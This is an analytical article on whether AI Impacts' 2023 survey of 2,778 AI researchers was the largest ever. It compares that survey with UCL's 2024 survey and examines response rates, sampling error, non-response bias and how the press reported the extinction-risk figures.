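# Was AI Impacts' 2023 Survey the Largest Survey of AI Researchers Ever?

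## The 2023 survey and what was claimed for it

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a questionnaire about the future of artificial intelligence. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, sent it to about 20,000 published AI researchers in October 2023, and 2,778 of them answered. When AI Impacts released the results in January 2024, it called the survey the largest of AI researchers to date. That was probably true at the time for surveys of what researchers think about AI, but a team at University College London (UCL) ran a larger one in the summer of 2024. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues report the team's analysis of 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026).

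The survey is part of a series called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace, co-founder and lead researcher of AI Impacts, led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions have stayed almost the same so that changes in the answers can show changes in opinion. According to Grace in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the paper on the 2016 edition was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

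### Who ran it and who paid for it

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the results. They posted it as a preprint, before peer review, in January 2024, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version in October 2025. The journal version has nine authors: five at AI Impacts, Julia Fabienne Sandkühler in psychology at the University of Bonn, Jan Brauner in computer science at Oxford, and two who are independent. Bonn's ethics committee approved the survey, and the team registered its analysis plan in advance.

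Two grant-makers, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for the project. Open Philanthropy has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources for the greatest possible benefit and that ranks AI among the main threats to humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quoted researchers who found the questions slanted towards catastrophe, and some of them suspected the movement's influence. Grace replies in the FAQ that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the budget went to paying respondents to make the sample less biased, and she thinks it would be odd to pay for a better sample and then spoil it for a funder's sake. This is a fair answer to a charge of tampering but a weaker one to the complaint about slant, because people who already think a risk is important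 may slant their questions without any thought of who is paying.

### Whom it asked

AI Impacts invited people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues, five of which are conferences. Leading computer science conferences, unlike those in most sciences, publish full peer-reviewed papers, and researchers often care more about these than about journal articles. NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) concentrate on machine learning, the study of systems that learn from data. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) cover the whole field, including older branches such as planning and automated reasoning. The sixth venue is the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*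 (JMLR).

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American that the survey's list of top venues left out FAccT and AIES, the conferences where AI ethics researchers publish. Her objection concerns which researchers the 2,778 respondents represent, and the survey could still be the largest of its field despite missing part of it.

The team collected about 21,800 names from the 2022 publications and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. It put the addresses in random order and used the first 2,006 for a pilot (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Half of the pilot group was offered $50 to take part and the other half was offered nothing. The half offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the rest of the pilot group. The team sent the main invitations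 on 15 October 2023, followed by four reminders, and closed the survey on 24 October. About 1,600 of the emails bounced. Of the 18,459 that did not, 15% received a response, which AI Impacts defined as a questionnaire with at least one answer. Of those who responded, 95% reached the end of the questionnaire.

### Why it was so much bigger than the 2022 survey

The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, so the 2023 survey was nearly four times its size. Grace and colleagues attribute the growth to the expansion from two venues, NeurIPS and ICML, to six. That explains only part of it, because in 2023 the team also wrote to every author whose address it could find. In 2022 it had written to a random half of its list, about 4,300 people.

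A rough calculation separates the two changes. Of the 2023 respondents, 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML, which makes about 1,600 people. The old two-venue rule, without the halving, would therefore have produced a survey more than twice the size of the 2022 one. The four added venues brought in the other 1,170 or so. Of the roughly 2,040 extra respondents, then, a little over half came from the new venues and the rest from writing to all the authors at the old ones. (The split is only approximate, because the two conferences did not have the same number of authors in both years.)

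Scientific American reported that the team broadened the survey partly in response to critics, who had complained that the earlier editions had too few respondents to represent the field.

### Why most questions have far fewer than 2,778 answers

Almost none of the survey's results are based on answers from all 2,778 respondents. To cover many topics with a short questionnaire, the team sent most questions to a random subset of respondents, usually between 5% and 50%. For example, each person estimated dates for only four of the 39 tasks, which included folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel.

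| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How good or bad the long-run impact of advanced AI will be | 2,704 |
| When machines will be able to do every task better than people | 1,714 |
| How much concern eleven AI-related scenarios deserve | 1,345 |
| When machines will be able to do every occupation better than people | 774 |
| What pace of AI progress would be best for humanity | 675 |
| Whether AI research by AI would set off an "intelligence explosion" | 299 |
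| When a given task on the list of 39 will be feasible | about 250 each |

According to AI Impacts, on average 96% of the people who saw a regular question answered it, so some readers were wrong to take the small numbers as a sign that many respondents had skipped questions. The survey assigned questions at random, so the 299 people who answered a question are a fair sample of the 2,778, though their answers give less precise estimates.

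Random allocation also let the team test how much the wording of a question mattered. For questions about timing, half of the respondents gave the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, and the other half gave the chance that it would have happened by fixed dates. The two formats should produce the same forecast, but the first gave a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every task within 17 years, and the second gave the same chance within 34 years.

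"Largest" describes the number of people who took part. For a reader interested in one particular result, the number who answered that question matters more, and it may be a tenth of the total. The larger total helped here too, raising the number of answers to the two questions that asked directly about human extinction from 149 and 162 in 2022 to 1,321 and 661 in 2023.

### High-level machine intelligence, medians and means

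Many of the questions concern high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether such machines could exist, regardless of whether anyone used them. A system that outperformed people at nearly everything would still not qualify.

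The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. The team fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average crossed 50%. A separate group of respondents answered a question about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and their date was 2116. The two conditions sound almost the same, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the forecasts are nearly seventy years apart.

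Journalists sometimes misreported these details. TIME's short profile *Katja Grace* gave the survey's estimate as a 10% chance that machines could outperform people in "almost every task" by 2027, a decade earlier than in the previous survey. The question was about every task, and the date had moved two years, from 2029 to 2027.

The results include both medians and means. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, and a few very high answers can raise it a lot. If five researchers put the chance of some event at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%. The "5% chance of extinction" in January 2024 headlines was a median.

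The question that nearly all respondents answered shows how much the two can differ. It asked them to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| Outcome of HLMI | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| Good on balance | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |

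The means add up to 100% but the medians to only 75%, since each median may come from a different person. Both columns show probabilities, which are easy to mistake for shares of respondents. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that 52% of respondents expected positive effects and 9% expected extremely negative ones, but those figures are mean probabilities (the 52% is 23% plus 29%). The share of respondents who thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one was 68%.

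### How the authors and the press worded the claim

The claim that the survey was the largest of its kind appeared in three places in January 2024, worded differently each time. The preprint's abstract opens with "In the largest survey of its kind". Its introduction describes the survey as, "to our knowledge", the largest of AI researchers to date. On its blog, AI Impacts called it "probably the biggest ever survey of AI researchers".

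The abstract's claim has no hedge, but "of its kind" limits it to a class of surveys that the authors did not define. That class could be as narrow as surveys that ask authors at top venues to forecast AI progress, where the main competition was the team's own earlier work. The introduction and the blog post make a bigger claim, about all surveys of AI researchers, and there the authors hedged. They needed to because nobody keeps a register of such surveys, so a team can only report that it searched for a larger one and found none.

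Most readers of a preprint stop at the abstract, and many of the journalists who covered this one seem to have done the same. VentureBeat called the survey "the largest study of its kind", which changes one word of the abstract's phrase. Scientific American called it "the biggest such poll to date", in an article otherwise full of doubts about the survey. TIME called it "the largest of its kind". These outlets repeated the claim as the abstract made it, without inflating it, but left out the caution that appears a page later.

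Two outlets were more careful. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* says the survey "appears to be the largest of its kind to date", although it wrongly dates the survey to December. The Decoder, despite its trouble with the means, attributed the claim to the people who ran the survey.

When TIME (2024) published its profile on 5 September, AI Impacts' survey was in a sense no longer the largest, because the UCL team had closed a larger one on 22 July. But the team did not publish its results until the following March, in UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), so TIME could hardly have known.

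The same excuse is harder to make for the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors*, which was published in October 2025, seven months after the UCL report. The new abstract drops the word "largest" and opens with the date and the number of respondents, but the introduction still describes the 2023 survey as, "to our knowledge", the largest of AI researchers "to date". Papers can spend a long time at a journal, so the sentence may simply not have been updated. Grace's FAQ correctly puts the claim in the past tense. She notes that the UCL survey is 53% larger, and says that "as far as we could tell" her own was the largest ever "at the time".

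## Whether it was the largest

Whether 2,778 responses made a record depends on who counts as an AI researcher, what counts as a survey, who counts as a respondent, and the date of the comparison. When AI Impacts announced its results in January 2024, most of these choices made little difference, because the known surveys of researchers' views on AI were much smaller. The claim that the survey was the largest is weaker if "survey" means a questionnaire on any subject. After July 2024, the claim is true only if "of its kind" is read narrowly.

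### The surveys that came before it

Grace and colleagues list eight earlier surveys of AI experts by other teams, the oldest from 2009. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the larger ones, conducted in autumn 2019. The team contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 or had answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey, and 524 completed at least part of the questionnaire. Besides asking for forecasts, the team asked how far respondents trusted companies, governments and armies with AI, and whether researchers should work on autonomous weapons.

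A second paper from the same survey is the best outside evidence on how big such surveys were at the time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, June 2022) mentions 19 surveys that had asked when machines would match people, the first published in 1972. It reports that its own survey, with 524 respondents, was larger than the other surveys of AI researchers the team had reviewed. The 2023 survey had more than five times as many respondents. This evidence is not fully independent, because two of the team, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had also co-written the paper on AI Impacts' 2016 survey. The two groups probably knew much the same literature and could have missed the same surveys.

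(The two papers disagree slightly about the 524. The first counts it out of everyone contacted, including the people from 2016. The second counts it out of the 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences alone, and reports another 84 responses from the 2016 group. The total was therefore either 524 or 608, and AI Impacts passed both figures in 2022.)

The survey closest in size is by Bao and colleagues and appeared in 2025. They found researchers through Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and invited only the corresponding author of each article. O'Donovan and colleagues put its size at 2,352 scientists, 426 fewer than the 2,778 who responded to AI Impacts' survey, but consider it more robust. They also mention a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 "AI experts".

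| Survey | Answers collected | Whom it invited | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | May–June 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly September–October 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524 |
| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 |
| O’Donovan and colleagues (UCL) | June–July 2024 | Authors of papers on arXiv | 4,260 |
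| ESPAI 2024 | 2024 | Authors at top AI venues | 1,580 |
| Bao and colleagues | Published 2025 | Authors in Web of Science | 2,352 |

Until 2023, the surveys in the table had grown slowly, and all drew on the same two conferences. AI Impacts' 2023 survey was larger than any of them under the usual definitions of "researcher" and "respondent". Even counting only the roughly 2,640 people who reached the end of the questionnaire, it had more than three times as many respondents as the next largest, AI Impacts' own 2022 survey.

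### Questionnaires about other things

The introduction to the paper on the 2023 survey makes its claim about surveys "of AI researchers" without limiting their topic. Taken literally, this includes any questionnaire that enough AI researchers have filled in. Many of these have little to do with the future of AI. Zhang and colleagues cite one on the immigration plans of AI professionals, another on their willingness to work on military projects, and a third on how computer scientists define AI.

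Two kinds of survey could plausibly have been larger than AI Impacts'. Conference organisers can ask their authors about peer review, and they already have every author's address, whereas AI Impacts had to look for them. Companies can also poll the data scientists who use their products, but many data scientists are not researchers, so a large poll of them would count against the claim only if AI research is defined loosely.

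The literal claim would be false if even one questionnaire to authors had received more than 2,778 responses. The list in Grace and colleagues cannot rule this out, because it covers only surveys about the progress and effects of AI. The literal claim is therefore unproven, and the introduction is right to qualify it with "to our knowledge".

The abstract's "of its kind" is safer because, on any ordinary reading, a poll about peer review or software tools is a different kind of survey. The hedge in the introduction covers the possibility that the authors missed something, but it does not narrow the claim. "The largest survey of AI researchers' views on the future of AI" would have been clearer and easier to defend.

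### The survey that overtook it

University College London's survey was larger mainly because the team defined AI researchers more broadly and invited about five times as many people. O'Donovan and colleagues could find no list of AI researchers, so they built one from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They took papers posted between 1 January 2020 and 23 February 2024 in arXiv's categories for artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. This gave them 43,325 papers by 165,226 different authors. They randomly selected 99,516 authors and sent each an invitation and two reminders. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team did not pay participants.

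A person could get onto this list by co-writing one paper in four years. The list includes scientists and engineers from other fields who had applied AI tools, and social scientists who study AI. AI Impacts would have invited such people only if they had published at one of its six venues in 2022. The UCL team chose arXiv partly because researchers outside universities use it, and 23% of its respondents worked in industry, government or the public sector. Respondents named 92 countries, most often the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%).

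UCL's survey is still the larger one if only people who mostly work on AI count. The UCL team asked how far each person's job involved AI, and 75% of the 4,260 respondents, or about 3,200 people, said "mostly". Another 20% said "somewhat", 4.7% said "slightly", and 32 people said "not at all". These answers partly address an objection that might be raised, that UCL got its larger number by using a looser definition of "AI researcher" that includes engineers who once used a neural network.

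A stricter definition of "AI researcher" could make AI Impacts' survey the larger one. If only people who have published at one of AI Impacts' six venues count, at least 65% of UCL's respondents would have to qualify for its survey to be larger. Many authors at these venues also post their papers on arXiv, but so do a great many people who have never had a paper accepted at NeurIPS. I would not assume the share was that high.

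Grace complained in the AI Impacts FAQ that the UCL team had selected the population itself and had not been transparent about it. The complaint about transparency is weaker since the team's 2026 paper, which gives the categories, the dates and the number of authors. The complaint about selection applies to both surveys, because AI Impacts also chose its six venues. But an outsider could rebuild the AI Impacts list more easily, because anyone can look up who published at NeurIPS in 2022. The UCL team describes its approach as "purposive, convenience sampling", which means choosing people who suit the study and are easy to reach.

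The two surveys also asked different kinds of questions. AI Impacts asked for dates and probabilities. The UCL team thinks such questions hide how uncertain and divided researchers are, so it asked about attitudes instead: what the risks and benefits are, who should be responsible for them, and what part the public should play. It took some questions from surveys of the British public so that it could compare researchers with the public. One item asked whether AI research will inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence (a system about as capable as people at most tasks). Just over half of respondents said it will, but the question mentioned no date, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* pointed out.

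If "of its kind" means surveys that ask AI researchers for forecasts, UCL's survey did not replace the 2023 survey as the largest, and the 2023 survey may well still be the largest. If it means surveys of what AI researchers think about AI, UCL's survey became the largest when it closed in July 2024, about nine months after the AI Impacts survey closed.

### Counting both surveys by the same rule

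The usual comparison of the two surveys, 4,260 respondents against 2,778, makes UCL's 53% larger, but it understates the difference because UCL counted more strictly. AI Impacts counted everyone who answered at least one question. At UCL, 7,595 people started the questionnaire and 5,318 completed it, and the team analysed only the 4,260 who had completed it and also clicked "yes" on a consent form.

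Figures in the FAQ allow a fairer comparison. Of the respondents, 95% reached the end. Grace also estimates that about 15% of people who look at the questions leave without answering any, which implies that roughly 3,270 people opened the survey.

| What counts as a response | ESPAI 2023 | UCL 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening or starting the questionnaire | about 3,270 | 7,595 |
| Answering at least one question | 2,778 | between 5,318 and 7,595 |
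| Reaching the end | about 2,640 | 5,318 |
| Inclusion in the published analysis | 2,778 | 4,260 |

When both surveys are counted by the same rule, UCL's was at least 90% larger, and by most rules it was more than twice as large. The counts are not perfectly comparable, since "started" may mean slightly different things in the two surveys, but no plausible correction would put AI Impacts ahead. Grace objects that UCL dropped about 20% of its completed questionnaires. That may matter for the quality of the results, but keeping them would have increased UCL's lead.

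The difference was even wider for many individual questions, because AI Impacts put most of its questions to only some of its respondents. UCL received 3,718 answers even to an open-ended question, more than the 2023 survey had respondents.

Differences like these are common in this literature. The forecasting paper by Zhang and colleagues uses only 296 of 524 responses, mostly because 214 people had not answered the forecasting questions. A technical error had left some questions out of some questionnaires, and the team had to send a corrected version the following March. The 296 usable forecasts are better compared with the 1,714 people who gave AI Impacts a date for high-level machine intelligence than with all 2,778 of its respondents. On that comparison, the 2023 survey was nearly six times as large.

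### Who has called which survey the largest since

When UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation published its survey in March 2025, it called it "the largest survey of AI researchers to date". Other versions of the claim were narrower. The UCL team's article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, written for Responsible AI UK, a British research programme that helped to fund the work, calls it the "largest international survey". Tech Brew reported the claim as being about the largest "social science survey" of AI researchers. By March 2026 the team was more cautious, and the abstract of its paper says that the survey is, "we think, the largest conducted". The paper criticises the design of the 2023 survey at some length but does not dispute its size.

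Any description of UCL's survey as the largest also needs a date, because researchers keep running new surveys. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on one in November 2026 in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

AI Impacts' journal paper, published in October 2025, called the 2023 survey the largest "to date", which was already outdated. Grace's FAQ, posted on the AI Impacts blog on October 31, used the corrected wording "at the time" and said that results from the 2024 survey were "coming soon".

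In late November 2026, after those results came out, AI Impacts' home page, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, wrongly described the 2024 survey as "the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time". The same page gives 2,778 respondents for the 2023 survey. The 2024 survey had 57% as many, so by number of respondents it was not the largest that AI Impacts had run. Grace uses nearly the same words correctly in the FAQ, where they refer to the 2023 survey.

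The home page also calls the whole series "the largest and longest-running survey of its kind", which is easier to defend. The four editions received 5,448 responses in total, more than the 4,260 that UCL analysed, although anyone who took part in more than one year is counted each time.

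## What the response rate and the sample size can show

A large sample reduces random sampling error, but not the bias that arises when the people who answer hold different opinions from the people who do not. The 2023 survey had enough respondents to make the random error small. The bias is harder to judge, because 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts could reach did not answer.

### How the counting changes the response rate

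AI Impacts started with the names on the 2022 papers and lost people at every step after that.

| Stage of the 2023 survey | People | Share of working addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Names collected | about 21,800 | |
| Email addresses found | 20,066 | |
| Working addresses | 18,459 | 100% |
| Opened the questionnaire | 3,270 | 17.7% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 15.0% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 14.4% |

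The usual response rate of 15% excludes emails that bounced. Dividing the 2,778 respondents by all 20,066 addresses gives 13.8%, and dividing by the number of names gives 12.7%. The 15% figure is the fairest measure of how people reacted to the invitation, because people whose emails bounced never saw it. But whether the respondents represent all the authors at the six venues also depends on those who never received the invitation.

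The UCL survey has two published response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, counting the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire out of 99,516 invited. Grace gives 4% in AI Impacts' FAQ, which matches the 4,260 people in the final analysis divided by the same number of invitations. Both are correct, but Grace compares her 4% with a 15% rate for AI Impacts' survey that was calculated under looser rules. The rates in the table below are based on all invitations for both surveys.

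| What counts as a response | ESPAI 2023 | UCL 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening or starting the questionnaire | 16.3% | 7.6% |
| Reaching the end | 13.2% | 5.3% |
| Inclusion in the published analysis | 13.8% | 4.3% |

AI Impacts' response rate was two to three times UCL's, depending on the rule used, rather than nearly four times. Some of the difference arose because UCL paid nobody, sent two reminders where AI Impacts sent at least four, and wrote to people whose papers were up to four years old, some of whom had probably changed address.

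Critics have also called 15% too low in itself, and some medical journals ask for response rates of at least 60%. Grace and colleagues reply that 15% is normal for a survey of this kind. They cite a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for a survey with more than 20,000 invitees was about 10%. This is a good defence of how the team ran the survey, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased. The smaller 2022 survey had a slightly higher rate, 17%.

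### Sampling error

Suppose AI Impacts had picked 2,778 researchers at random and every one of them had answered. If half of all researchers held some opinion, the share in the sample would be close to 50% but probably not exactly 50%. Statisticians call this chance difference sampling error, and the margin of error measures its likely size. For a share p among n people, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

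It is largest when p is 50%, which the table assumes.

| Number of answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 250 (a typical task on the list of 39) | ±6.2 points |
| 661 (one of the extinction questions) | ±3.8 points |
| 738 (all of the 2022 survey) | ±3.6 points |
| 2,778 (all of the 2023 survey) | ±1.9 points |
| 4,260 (the UCL survey) | ±1.5 points |

A survey needs four times as many people to halve its margin of error, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Growing from 738 respondents to 2,778 cut the margin by 1.7 percentage points, and adding the 1,482 more respondents that UCL's survey had would cut it by only another 0.4. Past a few thousand people, being the largest survey adds very little precision.

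The formula also assumes a random sample, but AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could find, and the 2,778 respondents decided for themselves whether to respond. The margins are reliable for comparing the 661 people who saw a particular question with the other respondents, because the survey software chose those 661 at random. The error could be larger than the margins suggest when the results are used to describe the whole field.

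### Non-response bias

A second formula shows what the missing 85% could do to a result:

population share = r × respondents' share + (1 − r) × non-respondents' share

Here r is the response rate. The survey measures r and the respondents' share, and nobody knows the non-respondents' share.

Nearly all respondents answered the question about the long-run outcome of HLMI, for example, and Grace and colleagues report that 58% of them gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. The share in the whole field could be anywhere from 9%, if no non-respondent would have done so, to 94%, if all of them would have. The survey cannot narrow that range without some assumption about the people who did not answer.

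The median for the whole field falls below 5% when fewer than half of its members would give 5% or more. If r is 0.15, that happens when fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would give 5% or more, since 0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 49% is about 50%. The last column below shows, for each case, how much more likely people who would give 5% or more must have been to respond than people who would give less.

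| Non-respondents who would give 5% or more (assumed) | Share of the whole field | Ratio of response rates |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 58% | 1.0 |
| 49% | 50% | 1.4 |
| 40% | 43% | 1.8 |
| 30% | 34% | 2.6 |
| 20% | 26% | 4.0 |

A ratio of 1.4 is small. It would mean that about 17% of the more worried group responded and about 13% of the rest. Such a small difference could change the median, so a perfect survey might have found 3% or 4% instead of 5%. The broader finding, that a large minority of researchers at least take the possibility seriously, is much more secure. The share would be as low as a quarter only if the more worried group had been about four times as likely to respond, which is hard to believe when the invitation did not mention risk.

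By the same formula, if respondents and non-respondents differ by ten points, the error is 9.6 points at UCL's 4.3% response rate and 8.5 points at AI Impacts' 15%. The higher rate reduces the error by only about one point, unless the effort that produced it also brought in people with different views.

The classic example of a very large survey that got the wrong answer is the 1936 election poll by the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine. It mailed about 10 million ballots and got back about 2.4 million, which gave it a higher response rate than AI Impacts' survey and a margin of error below a tenth of a percentage point. The magazine predicted that Alf Landon would beat President Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. Its mailing lists relied heavily on telephone directories and car registrations, so they overrepresented richer voters, and Landon's supporters were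 more likely to reply.

### Who answered

Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face received an invitation and ignored it, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for more work. She suggested to Scientific American that such surveys attract people who get less email and people "keen to have their voices heard", and therefore draw more junior researchers.

The team's own check supports her point about seniority. Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. But this matters only if senior researchers think differently, and they mostly do not seem to.

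| Group of respondents | Gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5% |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 57.8% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Began a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect, which is right when seniority is measured by citations. But the share of respondents who answered at least 5% declines with years in the field. Among people with 20 years or more, it is below half, so their median is below 5%. This group is probably too small to move the overall median far, since the median respondent had worked in their area for five years.

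The same check found larger imbalances elsewhere. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. The median probability of extinction was 5% among both industry and academic respondents. Women gave less extreme answers in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of both respondents and non-respondents. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. The median probability of extinction was 10% among respondents who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America. Grace points out in the FAQ that the lower response rate from Asia would make the survey understate concern.

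These comparisons are reassuring about the traits the team could look up, but they cannot detect a difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents of the same sex, region and citation count. The difference would not have to be big to change the median. On the measure that gives 61% for industry, the median would fall below 5% if people who gave less than 5% were 82% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Still, whether someone has time for a questionnaire, or any use for $50, depends much more directly on their job than on their view on a question they have not yet seen.

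Mitchell's complaint about the missing ethics conferences is a different problem, and no response rate could fix it, because the formula covers only people on the list. The nearest thing to a reply is a comparison between the venues. Respondents from the four venues added in 2023 differed from those at NeurIPS and ICML by only about three months in their forecast for HLMI. That shows that the choice among technical venues hardly matters, but says little about conferences on fairness and accountability. (Some researchers who work on AI ethics were on the list anyway, or Mitchell would not have received her invitation.)

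### Whether worried researchers were keener to answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them were asked from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He clearly declined because of his opinion of the questions, and if many others did so for the same reason, the results would be biased towards concern.

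At most 492 people could have done so after opening the survey, because that is how many opened it and answered nothing. Grace notes in AI Impacts' FAQ that these people could see at most three pages, and that only the third mentioned extinction. If all 492 would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, adding them to the respondents would lower the share who gave 5% or more from 58% to 49%. That would be just enough to bring the median under 5%, but it requires every one of them to be a sceptic, including those who ran out of time.

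Others may have refused without looking. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link for explaining why, and only 12 people used it. Two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including campaigns to slow AI down. Grace guesses from this that opinion might account for about 10% of non-response. If that 10% would all have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share of the whole field answering 5% or more would be 53%, and the median would stay at 5%. But with only 12 explanations, the true figure could be several times higher than 10%, and if it were two in twelve, the share answering 5% or more would be just under half.

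AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions about AI from affecting whether they responded. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", but it also named some of the team and linked to past surveys, so a curious recipient could have worked out more. In 2022 Grace tried different logos on the invitations, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its warnings about AI. Every combination got a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders. She admits that this was not a careful experiment, but the rates would probably have differed more if the cause had strongly attracted people.

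The $50 payment had the same purpose. It gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to spend 15 minutes on the survey, and it had worked in the pilot. It may also have tilted the sample towards students and academics, to whom $50 is worth more than to an engineer at a large company. As a stronger test in future, Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and estimating how that changes the results.

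Since 95% of those who started the survey finished it, few can have left in protest at the questions on extinction. Grace also works through a worst case in which the least worried 5% dropped out and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the final extinction question. The medians would still be 5%. This is convincing for 2023, but would be less so for 2022, when only 73% finished.

Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had hardly considered the subject. The survey asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 10.3% chose "a great deal". Among those who chose "very little" or "a little", the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as among all respondents. This group excludes AI safety enthusiasts, so they did not create the overall 5% median by responding in large numbers.

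But this check, too, covers only people who responded. Some researchers have given the subject little thought because they consider it silly, and they may be less willing to fill in a questionnaire about the future of AI than colleagues who are just busy with other things. If so, among researchers who had thought little about the subject, respondents would be more worried than non-respondents, and no comparison among respondents could reveal this. The vague invitation and the payment make a large effect of this kind unlikely, but a small one would be enough to move the median from 5% to 4%.

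### Opinion and truth

Even if every author on the list had answered, the survey would have measured the field's opinion exactly, but that opinion could still have been wrong. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before giving a number. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but argues that they are still worth having, partly because people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The survey shows that some do, whether or not they are right.

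One of the survey's forecasts has already been severely tested. The survey asked when AI, given some famous open problems in mathematics such as the Millennium Prize problems, would be able to solve one of them "without more input from humans". In the January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance within 27 years, or by about 2050. Respondents expected this task to take the longest of the 39.

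AI took about three years to help solve the most famous of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It is one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Yates (2026) reported in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found "working with Claude", the company's AI model. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the next day. OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven, in September, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician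 just solved math’s most famous problem*.

Alpöge worked with the model, so his proof may not meet the survey's condition about human input. A 50% chance by 2050 also leaves some chance of a much earlier date, so one early result cannot refute the forecast. Even so, 2050 now looks far too late for the 50% mark.

About 250 people answered the question, and ten times as many would probably have given much the same date with a smaller margin of error. Averaging many guesses cancels out errors in opposite directions, but it keeps the errors that most of the group share. The mathematics forecast underestimated how fast AI would improve, but we can't infer from this whether the same researchers put the risk of extinction too high or too low.

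## The extinction questions and how their answers were reported

AI Impacts asked about catastrophe from AI in four ways. Depending on the wording, the median answer was 5% or 10% and the mean was between 9% and 19.4%. Most headlines used the 5% figure.

### The four questions

One of the four questions was about the long-run impact of HLMI, and the worst of its five outcomes was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other three were directly about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (an "extinction-level outcome" below).

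| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run question: the impact of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General question: future AI advances cause an extinction-level outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
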